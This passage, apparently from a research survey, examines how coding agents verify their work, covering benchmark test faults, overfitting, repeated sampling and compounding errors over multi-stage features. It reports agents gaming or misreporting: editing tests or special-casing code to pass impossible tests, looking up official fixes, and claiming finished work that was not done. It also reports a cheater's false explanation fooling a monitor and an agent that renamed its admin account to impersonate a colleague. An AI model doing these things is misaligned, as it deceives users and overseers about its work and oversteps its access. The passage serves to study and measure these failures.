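Self-review took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt and solved five fewer issues, though that difference could be due to chance. The agent rarely changed its first guess about where the fault was, editing an average of only 1.1 different places across its attempts on an issue.

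Mohsin and colleagues address this with differential verification, which runs the agent's own test twice, with and without the patch. If the test fails without the patch and passes with it, the patch has at least changed the behaviour that the test measures. If the test passes both times, it did not trigger the fault, so the patch scores zero and the system stops searching that part of the program. The system considers up to eight combinations of edit location and repair approach.

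A confirmed difference scores 1.0, or 1.2 if the project's existing tests still pass and the new test runs the changed lines. Either score is enough to stop the search, so a patch can end it even if an existing test fails, because the system treats that failure as predating the patch. A pass with no usable result from the reverted code scores only 0.3.

The second run accounts for most of the improvement over eight plain attempts. Without it, the score was 47.4%, close to the 46.8% for the plain attempts. Stopping early saved steps but didn't change the number of issues solved.

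Differential verification filters out irrelevant tests but not incomplete ones. In the Django example, a test with a non-empty list fails on the old code, which silently converts the list, and passes on the faulty first patch, so it would count as a confirmed difference. ExecCritic's admission rule would also admit this test. To find the fault, the test writer would have to think of testing an empty list.

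Better evidence doesn't always lead to better patches either. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the harness replayed each passing check on the faulty code and reported the result to the agent. With this feedback, 13.6% of runs ended with only uninformative evidence, compared with 21.4% when the agent got a general reminder to consider what its checks covered. But the share of issues solved rose only from 66.0% to 66.8%, a difference well within chance. Xu and Wu let the agent decide how to respond to the results, whereas Mohsin and colleagues' harness used its results to abandon locations, continue the search and choose among patches. That may explain the different outcomes, although the models and issues also differed.

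Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model to write more demanding tests. A harness made plausible but wrong variants of each patch, for example by altering a boundary condition, and the model earned credit for each variant that its test rejected. A rejection counted only if an assertion (a statement in the test of what should be true) failed, not if the test crashed. Training raised the median number of assertions per test from 0 to 11. On a fixed collection of patches, the share of wrong patches that the tests accepted fell from 27.0% to 12.6%, while the share of right ones accepted rose from 72% to 80%. The tests did best on the kinds of error used in training, rejecting 91% of those variants but only 74% of the wrong patches that other systems had written in real attempts at a fix.

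Better tests helped even when an untrained model wrote the patches. On 270 issues excluded from training, replacing only the model that wrote the tests raised the share solved from 31.9% to 36.5%. Replacing only the model that wrote the patches raised it to 38.5%, and replacing both raised it to 43.0%. The combined gain was almost exactly the sum of the two separate gains, which was also roughly true for Tao and colleagues' agents.

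### Faults in the benchmark

All these scores treat the hidden tests as the standard of correctness, and many of those tests are faulty. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on one way of writing the solution. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a working patch fails if it uses another name.
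- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and required things that the issue didn't ask for. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault, but its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The benchmark also accepts some incorrect patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, an earlier study cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that on average 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong.

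Models may also have memorized the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some official repairs, sometimes word for word. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, so 418 problems, or 83.6% of the benchmark, have no known fault. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.7% with generated tests, so it must have passed at least ten of the faulty problems, either by guessing the unstated requirements or by recalling them.

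These faults affect some of Tao and colleagues' comparisons more than others. Memory of the benchmark should help the same Repair agent about equally whichever tests it gets. But the official tests have an unfair advantage because their error messages can reveal requirements that the issue leaves out, such as the name `get_annotation`. Tests written faithfully from the issue can't supply that information, so generated tests probably can't fully close the gap with official ones. Memory could also help a model write tests that agree with an official repair it has seen. OpenAI found much less evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, which may be another reason generated tests helped so little there.

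## Passing the tests without doing what was asked

An agent can spoil a correct patch by trying to pass a generated test that is too strict, as happened in Tao and colleagues' experiments. A test that is too lenient can let a wrong patch through. As with the olympiad proofs, revising until a check passes tends to leave the faults that the check can't detect.

### Overfitting and reward hacking

Without intending to cheat, an agent can write a wrong patch that passes the tests. It overfits to the tests by treating them as fair examples of what the user wants, fixing the program for those examples and overlooking other cases. In reward hacking, the agent passes in a way that it has good reason to think the user doesn't want, such as editing the test. Both get the same score, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the agent passed.

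Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call a pass a violation only if the agent bypassed the evaluation or misrepresented its work, did so knowingly, and thereby affected its grade or meant to. They call any other pass without a real solution "unearned". Even people find these distinctions hard to apply. When two of the researchers sorted 39 runs into legitimate, unearned and violation, they disagreed on eight.

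### Why more attempts stop helping

The simplest loop keeps asking the model for new programs until one passes the tests, without revising earlier ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed why this method's accuracy has a ceiling. Suppose that on some task 30% of a model's programs are right and another 10% are wrong but pass the tests. Three quarters of the programs that pass are then right, however many attempts the model gets. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will always do better.

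To measure the effect, Stroebl and colleagues used the ordinary tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and much longer hidden test suites as the grader. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Extra attempts can also do net harm, because they mostly go to tasks the model can't do. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard. On the easy tasks, 50% of attempts are right and 5% are wrong but pass the tests. On the hard tasks, 1% are right and 4% are wrong but pass.

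| Attempts allowed per task | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 4.5 | 85% |
| 4 | 45.4 | 11.8 | 79% |
| 10 | 49.5 | 20.6 | 71% |
| 100 | 55.4 | 44.3 | 56% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds about 6 correct programs and 24 wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit here is four attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was often below ten, even when they treated computing as free. It could be zero when the model was weak and bugs did a lot of harm.

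The models in that study are old and the problems short, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Refinement differs in that the reviser sees how the last attempt failed. It may then fix the underlying fault, or only the particular case in the test.

### What refinement added on TDD-Bench Verified

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often each happens. They used TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and two models that are now well out of date. For each issue, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test. The test had to fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. If it didn't, a loop revised the patch or the test, up to 15 times. They then ran the hidden tests on every patch that the generated test had accepted.

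| Model | Stage | Accepted patches | Passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 179 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 187 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 118 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 127 | 71 (35.9%) |

The loop added 22 accepted patches for each model, of which 8 were correct for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o. It therefore increased the number of correct patches, but most of the accepted patches it added were wrong.

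Claude's net gain was five issues out of 449 rather than eight, because one of the eight had passed the hidden tests before refinement, and on two other issues the loop turned a correct patch into a wrong one. Since only two correct patches became wrong, at least 12 of the 14 new failures were already wrong when they entered the loop. A failing test had given some warning that they were wrong, and refinement removed that warning without fixing them.

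The higher failure rate doesn't by itself show that refinement makes patches worse. Only patches that had failed the generated test entered the loop, so they probably came from harder issues. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, noting that both the number of failures and the total changed and that the result concerns one particular loop. Some of the failures may also be valid patches, because these tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, where many hidden tests require details that the issue never mentions.

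One of the examples looks like an honest mistake. Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, `{'foo': 'bar'}`, when they should have used JSON's double quotes. The generated test checked only that value. The refined patch converted values to JSON and displayed the placeholder for an empty field whenever the conversion failed. The patch failed because one of the hidden tests checked that the page showed an invalid JSON value unchanged.

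Hiding information from the reviser reduced the number of correct patches as well as wrong ones. When Ahmed and colleagues ran the loop with Claude and told the reviser only whether the test passed, it produced 18 accepted patches instead of 22, and 13 of the 18 were wrong. When they also withheld other diagnostic information, it produced 14, of which 8 were wrong. Freezing the test would not have helped much either, since 18 of Claude's 22 successful refinements changed only the program.

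Better tests helped more. When the loop used the official tests for each issue, only 13 of the 223 Claude patches that passed them were wrong, all because they broke something that had worked before. Checking coverage may be an easier way to spot overfitted patches. The generated test ran every changed line of a typical correct patch, but less than 80% of the changed lines in a typical overfitted one.

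### When features have to work together

Larger programs leave more room for this kind of failure. In *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the features in combination. For example, in a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows, and a hidden test required both in one query. The specification given to the agents required the features to work together.

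Nearly every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the harness searched for solutions. This gap tended to grow with the size of the program. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 on tasks needing more than 25,000. Longer searches did not close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse as the search went on.

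Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Some cases are flagrant, such as a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. But many failures came from features that worked separately and didn't share data properly, an ordinary mistake in a large program. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if the main problem is lack of skill.

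### A working demo and an unused library

Even a thorough set of tests may check the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, meaning code that other programmers can use in their applications. The original was written for React, and the new version had to work in Angular, another web framework. The agents could read and run the original, so they had a complete specification.

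The researchers checked the result with 222 tests of the table's behaviour. The tests ran on a small demo application, because a library does nothing visible until an application uses it. In some runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked and see which ones failed, but could not see the test code. Of the 18 runs, half used Claude Opus 4.7 and half used GPT-5.5.

| Condition | Runs | Tests passed | Runs where the demo bypassed the library |
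|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Access, with a warning that the tests are not the goal | 6 | 221–222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 |
| Access, without the warning | 6 | 221–222 | 5 |

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. With access, scores were almost perfect, but in seven of twelve runs the demo contained some of the code that belonged in the library. The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them.

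Ma and colleagues found this by tracing four functions of the table (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) through the source code. For each function, they recorded whether the demo called the library, bypassed a working version in the library, or did the job itself because the library had no version. They then checked the unused versions by replacing the library's code with code that does nothing. None of the twelve pieces of library code they had classed as unused made a difference to the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after this change, so the library could not have been doing the resizing. In a Claude run with the same perfect score, the same change broke 12 of the 29.

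The agents did not mention any of this in their closing messages. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported a finished table with sorting, selection and resizing and cited its 222 passed tests, but it had put everything in a single 1,758-line application file and produced no library.

Ma and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because the tests were fair, meaning a correct library would pass all of them. These runs would still count as reward hacking under the broader definition, which is satisfying a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. It is harder to tell whether the agents did this intentionally. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate, but the researchers also consider it possible that the agents failed to notice the difference between what they had built and what they described.

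Withholding the tests is a poor solution, since the agents then missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. They wrote their own tests, but none of these tests ran the table in a browser. It might be better to keep the behavioural tests and add one that loads the library into an application the agent didn't write. With only three runs per model in each condition, the study shows that this failure occurs but gives little indication of how common it is.

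### Tests that no correct program can pass

Evidence of intent is clearer when a model cannot pass the tests honestly. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing programming problems and altered their tests to contradict the specification. One problem asks how many numbers in a range are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with divisor 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test expects 3. In other problems, they kept the original check and added a second one that contradicts it.

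The models had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could therefore pass only by breaking these instructions. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass, but only in the tested case.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems adapted from SWE-bench with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory checks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory set, and o3 passed 49%. Pass rates were much lower on short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one altered value.

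Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions and the harness, using the problems with contradictory checks:

| Change | Problems | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
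| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to flag the task and end the run | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to flag the task and end the run | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The flag is a form of abstention, and its effect suggests that the loop caused some of the cheating. The model was already under strict instructions to stop when it found a bad test, but the harness kept reporting failures and requesting another submission. The flag gave the model a way to end the loop without cheating. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

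Limiting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them brought cheating close to zero but lowered scores on the original, solvable problems. Making them read-only preserved those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, although models could still write code aimed at the tested case. Using another model to detect cheating was less reliable. On the SWE-bench problems, two Claude models caught 42% to 65% of the cheating. In one case, the cheating model wrote that it was keeping the code compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted that explanation.

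The benchmark probably overstates deliberate cheating somewhat. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, object that an agent given a contradictory test can repair it and say so openly, which many users would welcome. Some of the altered test files are also broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 SWE-bench problems with one altered value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory checks, for faults such as files that don't compile. Zhong and colleagues' quality check could miss such faults because it only confirmed that the original solution failed the altered tests, and every solution fails a test file that can't run. The comparisons in the table are less exposed to both problems than the absolute rates.

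### Cheating by current models

Newer models differ a great deal. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave models programming problems with one faulty test. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. With an added sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The sentence only described how the harness worked, and the instructions still forbade cheating.

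Agents also copied one another. After seeing that the harness had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too. A good verifier did not fully prevent this copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Luo, Luu and colleagues found that the most common violation on ordinary benchmarks, where an honest solution exists, was looking up the official fix in the project's stored history. They examined SWE-bench Pro tasks that the models had passed and calculated the share in which at least one passing attempt was a violation. This share rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero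 for GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the fall comes from how the rate is calculated, because a model that stops looking up the answer may fail the task, and failed tasks are excluded. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67%, so most of the improvement between those two models looks real. Harnesses and network access varied between models, so smaller differences are hard to interpret.

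A model that behaves honestly on software tasks may cheat on others. *CheatBench* gives agents difficult assignments in ten areas and makes a dishonest shortcut available, such as a file with the answers. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks, yet its average cheating rate over all ten areas was 72%. The averages for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work often reduced cheating but did not end it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. Phan and colleagues point out that a low cheating rate shows only that an agent passed up these shortcuts.

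### A compiler that held up on new programs

An agent can pass a small set of tests with code that also works beyond them. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) looked for reward hacking in Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote under human supervision. Axon has formal proofs for much of the process of translating programs into processor instructions, but not all of it. The agent had checked its work on only a small set of benchmark programs, so it could have fitted the unproven parts to those programs.

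Rinard tested the compiler on random programs that the agent had never seen. In the part that models and prints processor instructions, 6,760 of 8,200 programs exposed a defect. After a coding agent made five repairs, the next 4,600 exposed none. In the part that makes programs faster, four hours of new tests passed after 13 repairs. More than 9,000 programs generated in two other ways then exposed only one more defect.

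The small number of repairs is the main evidence that the agent didn't write the compiler around its benchmarks. If it had, new programs would have kept failing in new ways, and each repair would have fixed little beyond the programs that prompted it. The results fit much better with a few small faults that affected many programs. Rinard also read the repairs and found no sign of reward hacking.

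One repair arguably avoided a fault rather than fixing it. The compiler was moving a calculation out of a loop to save time, but the certificate meant to prove this safe was faulty, so the checker rejected it. Instead of correcting the certificate, the agent made the compiler skip that optimisation in such cases, which stopped the rejections but made no program faster. Rinard treats this as a reasonable engineering decision, and no optimisation was lost, because the compiler had already been discarding the ones the checker rejected.

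The study covers only one compiler. A coding agent also wrote the programs that generated the random tests, so the tests could miss the same cases that the compiler handles wrongly. The procedure was still much harder to overfit than the loops described above. After each round of repairs, the compiler was tested on a new set of random programs, so a repair that worked only for the old ones would probably have failed.

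## Extending one's own code without outside feedback

Rinard tested Axon on new programs after every round of repairs. A developer who repeatedly asks an agent to extend a feature may run no tests in between, and each extension then builds on whatever code the agent left. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well coding agents do in this situation.

### One feature in three stages

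One example is a feature for starting jobs from a program. The agent first writes `app.run()`, which starts a run and returns its identifier. The next request is for `app.runAndWait()`, which calls `app.run()` and waits for the run to finish. The last request is to extend the feature to accept files and add `files.upload()`. If `app.run()` returned the wrong identifier, `app.runAndWait()` could fail its tests even if the waiting code were correct.

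FeatureArc contains 73 features, taken from the histories of real projects in four programming languages. Each feature has 2 to 10 stages, with 263 stages in all. For each stage, the agent receives a description of the required behaviour and a contract listing the names, inputs and error messages to use. It keeps the same conversation and workspace throughout, and it can write and run its own tests. After each stage, the harness runs hidden tests of the new behaviour and of behaviour that already worked. It doesn't report the result to the agent or undo a failed stage. At the end, another set of hidden tests checks the whole feature.

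### How one failure ends a feature

The ten agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs but delivered a working feature in 28.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on both measures, with 83.6% and 49.3%.

A large fall would occur even if the stages succeeded or failed independently. When every earlier stage had passed, agents passed the next one 70.1% of the time. At that rate, a two-stage feature would succeed in 0.627 × 0.701 = 44% of runs, a three-stage feature in 31% and a four-stage feature in 22%. Averaged over FeatureArc's mix of lengths, this comes to about 28%, almost exactly the measured result. Some agreement is expected, because the 70.1% comes from the same runs. Agents also completed features with five or more stages in only 2 of 130 runs, well below the 15 or so that the calculation predicts. There are only 13 such features, so a few unusually hard ones could explain the shortfall.

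Cuadron and Gupta found a similar pattern in longer sequences. Their benchmark gives an agent 20 requests in a row on one project. Each request starts a new conversation, and the agent again gets no feedback. If the chance of a first failure were the same at every request, Claude Opus 5.5 would have completed all 20 without a failure in 56.8% of sequences. It did so in 55.7%, and the prediction was within three percentage points of the actual rate for all ten models.

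So compounding is enough to explain why few features get finished. The effect of inherited errors shows up after the first failure. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of the stages that followed a passed stage, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. If stages were independent, both rates would be about 70%. Only 14 of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage ended with a working feature.

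### Inherited errors and harder tasks

An agent that fails one stage might fail the next because its earlier code is broken, because the feature is hard, or because the agent is weak. To control for the feature's difficulty, Wang and colleagues compared agents that had passed the previous stage with agents that had failed it, on the same stage of the same feature. The gap barely narrowed, with pass rates of 72.6% and 29.0% over 109 stages. Weaker agents are probably overrepresented among those that had failed, but the best and worst agents differ by only 28 percentage points over all stages, so general ability can't easily explain a 44-point gap. The comparison can't show whether an agent failed because its earlier code was broken or because it had misunderstood the feature and carried the misunderstanding into its new code.

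A cleaner test is to give the same agent the same request on two versions of the code. Cuadron and Gupta did this with requests that immediately followed one the agent had unknowingly got wrong, and counted only failures on the new request's own tests.

| Model | Failure rate after a correct request | After an error, starting from the developers' code | After an error, starting from the agent's faulty code |
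|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.8% | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 5.6% | 25.0% |

For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the requests that follow an error are harder even on the developers' code, and this added difficulty accounts for about 9 points of the increase. The faulty code adds roughly another 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, though the true effect for Fable 5 could be zero.

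Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, made the same kind of comparison for 1,996 tasks in three-task sequences. When an agent's earlier work failed its tests, the agent solved the next task 7.6 percentage points less often than it did from the developers' code. When its earlier work passed, there was no clear difference, so agent-written code doesn't seem inherently harder to build on.

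Their results also show how much failures cluster on hard tasks. When agents started from the developers' code, and so inherited nothing from their own earlier work, they fully resolved 54.3% of the tasks that came after their own work had passed its tests and 23.7% of those that came after it had failed. Weaker agents contribute to that gap too, but it suggests that the difference between FeatureArc's 70.2% and 22.6% may not be purely an effect of inherited errors.

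Even so, inherited errors probably do more damage in FeatureArc than in the other two benchmarks. Its later stages extend the same feature and often call the earlier code directly, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks that Pan and colleagues used were functionally independent of the earlier ones.

The studies differ more on how often agents break code that works. In FeatureArc, only 7.3% of runs that had passed their tests of new behaviour at every stage failed the final test of that behaviour. In Cuadron and Gupta's longer sequences, a judge model attributed 44% of first failures to agents breaking working code. Starting each request in a fresh conversation may be part of the reason, since the agent no longer remembers why it wrote something. In one run, GPT-5.6 found in the project's history that some code had been "only just added". It concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve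 and redesigned the code, which broke two tests of its own previous work.

### Tests that say little about correctness

In FeatureArc, agents showed no sign of noticing the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so finding errors seems to be the main obstacle. Agents also spent about the same share of their tool calls on testing after a failed stage as after a passed one.

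The agents' own tests usually passed even when the code was wrong, which gave the agents little reason to revisit it. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with a passing self-test, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing self-test and 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that agents ended on a passing self-test in about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and 70% of those that failed them.

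| Previous stage | Hidden tests pass, all stages | Hidden tests pass, stages ending with a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

A passing self-test raises the chance of success by only one or two points, whether or not the previous stage failed. Stages that pass their self-test succeed much less often after a failed stage, almost entirely because success is rarer after a failure overall.

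Hard stages could distort the comparison between passing and failing self-tests, because agents may fail both their own tests and the hidden ones more often on those stages. Wang and colleagues therefore took 161 stages that some agents had ended with a passing self-test and others with a failing one. They calculated each group's pass rate on the hidden tests within each stage, then averaged over the stages. The average was 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one, a difference of just five points. As before, this holds the task constant but not the agent.

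The final self-test may understate how useful testing was along the way. Agents often revise until their tests pass, so a test that exposed a fault and led to a repair counts only as a pass. Luo and colleagues looked at agents' first complete solutions, where the agents' checks were much better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. Cuadron and Gupta also looked at finished work and found a result close to FeatureArc's. Agents got 8.3% of requests wrong when they had a passing test run, compared with 8.6% of all requests.

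Many tests also had the wrong expected result. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion, yet 45% of those stages failed the hidden tests. FeatureArc reports its first author's review of a sample of 60 failures in which the agent had covered every criterion, passed its own test and not just come from a failed stage. In 34 of them, the specifications explicitly stated the first requirement that the code missed. In another 12, the requirement followed from the specifications, and in the other 14 it followed from the project's original code. The agents could have worked out the right behaviour in all 60, but had apparently made the same mistake in the code and the test. Tao and colleagues used a separate test writer to reduce this risk.

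When a self-test failed, agents usually dismissed the failure. They ended 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of those they said the failure was unrelated or had existed before. They had checked by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of the 321. Some dismissals were probably right, since projects often have tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the current change. But even a failure that was present at the start of the stage may be the agent's own error, because the starting code includes its work from earlier stages.

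### How the labels were assigned

The pass rates come directly from tests, but deciding whether an agent noticed or inherited an error required judgment. Three models read each run and assigned labels by majority vote, and the first author settled cases where all three disagreed. The models judged the agent's behaviour before they saw the hidden tests, then used the test results to diagnose the failure. They attributed 47.1% of failures in later stages entirely to an earlier defect and another 25.9% partly to one.

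The first author also labelled 180 stages without seeing the judge models' answers. The author and the models agreed on all 90 applicable judgments about inheritance and on 56 of 60 about whether the agent had noticed an earlier error. The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because always answering "not noticed" would produce agreement about 95% of the time. Agreement among the three judge models was still very high after correcting for chance (0.94, where 1 is perfect), though they could share a bias. One of them, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the ten agents under test, and Tencent researchers led the benchmark. Hunyuan had the lowest share of unnoticed errors among the ten, at 90.2%.

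### Misreading a check that ran

Even a well-designed test doesn't help if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave models records of test runs and asked them to report the facts and reach a verdict. In one condition, a Qwen3 model got the facts right in 40 of 50 responses but the verdict right in only 32, because in eight responses it reported the facts correctly and then wrongly declined to decide. The reverse occurred in a further experiment, where all 122 verdicts the models delivered were correct, but 16 came with misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the record supported.

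A test can also pass because of an operation it wasn't meant to check. Django has a wrapper for program output whose `flush()` method, meant to send any waiting text immediately, did nothing to the underlying output. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes more text, and then checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point. A Qwen model changed the wrapper so that every write caused a flush, which made the test pass even though `flush()` itself was still broken. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before calling `flush()`, the fault appeared. The patch also made the wrapper crash on outputs that can't be flushed, which had worked before.

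In another of Gao's cases, an agent's edit broke a Django function that the test runner needs before it can run any tests. Neither requested test ran, but the agent still reported that it had fixed the issue. These repair runs used two fairly small open models on 31 tasks, which Gao selected for their relevance to such problems, so they don't show how common the failures are. Still, an agent building the next stage on `flush()` could inherit a fault even though the code had passed an official test.

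### Errors in the conversation and errors in the code

FeatureArc's agents keep one conversation, so their mistakes remain in the model's input as well as in the code. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mistakes in a model's input cause new ones. At each turn, a model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced its earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, and counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Using a larger model reduced the loss of accuracy from long histories, but not the loss from errors in them.

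Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family were the exception. Their accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring back to those answers. Errors within a single chain of reasoning may be harder to recover from. According to *FoE* (2026), fixing a later error usually doesn't prevent new ones if the mistake that led to it remains.

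Models can also repeat earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions after showing them wrong answers. More than 75% of their incorrect choices repeated an error already in the conversation, and seeing earlier answers made the models more confident even when those answers were wrong.

For current coding agents, the faulty code seems to matter more than the conversation. In a version of their experiment with one continuous conversation, Cuadron and Gupta sometimes started a new conversation after an error but left the code unchanged. This made no clear difference for GPT-5.6 or Kimi K3, and Fable 5 did about four points worse. Conversation length doesn't explain FeatureArc's results well either, because among runs with no earlier failure, agents were no less likely to pass later stages than earlier ones.

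Removing errors from the conversation can even be harmful. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often repeat a tool call that has just failed, and that deleting the failed call before a retry made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. The deletion restores the input that led to the bad call, so the model tends to make the same call again.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) directly separated the two kinds of error in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In one of their tasks, an agent fills in a plan by looking up the right value for each slot. They paused 319 runs after the agent entered a wrong value, edited the history without changing the plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

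| Change to the history | Remaining target slots filled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| Added note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Added note stating the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The honest note gives away an answer, so most of its benefit is unsurprising. The loss from the rewritten history is more interesting because that history also contains the correct value. The model may treat the slot as finished and not return to it, but that doesn't explain the loss on other slots, which was larger.

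An agent in FeatureArc that has declared a faulty stage complete similarly has a record of success and an error still in the code. Telling the agent about the error helps more than starting a new conversation. When Cuadron and Gupta's agents received an outside message that verification had failed and then repaired the code, they failed the next request only 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% when the repair was unsuccessful. The successful repairs may have been on easier projects, but sending the message after every failed request, with one chance to repair, also raised the share of 20-request sequences that ended with everything working from 51% to 59%.

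## Failed runs in which the evidence was ignored

Telling an agent about its error helps, but an agent can also fail when it already has the evidence. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching for Alex. It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressed the message to Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had copied nothing and its account was still renamed.

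*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, from Villanova University, uses this run as its main example. The agent did something outside its task, wrote to the wrong person, acted as if it had reached Alex, and never checked, although two of its observations contained the evidence. None of these steps is a familiar kind of model error. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in 95 other failed runs.

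### Recording how a run failed

The runs came from six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. In Magentic-One (29 runs), an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent (59 runs), a manager assembles a team of named experts. The remaining seven runs came from the other four systems.

Claude read each transcript in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. The most important were:

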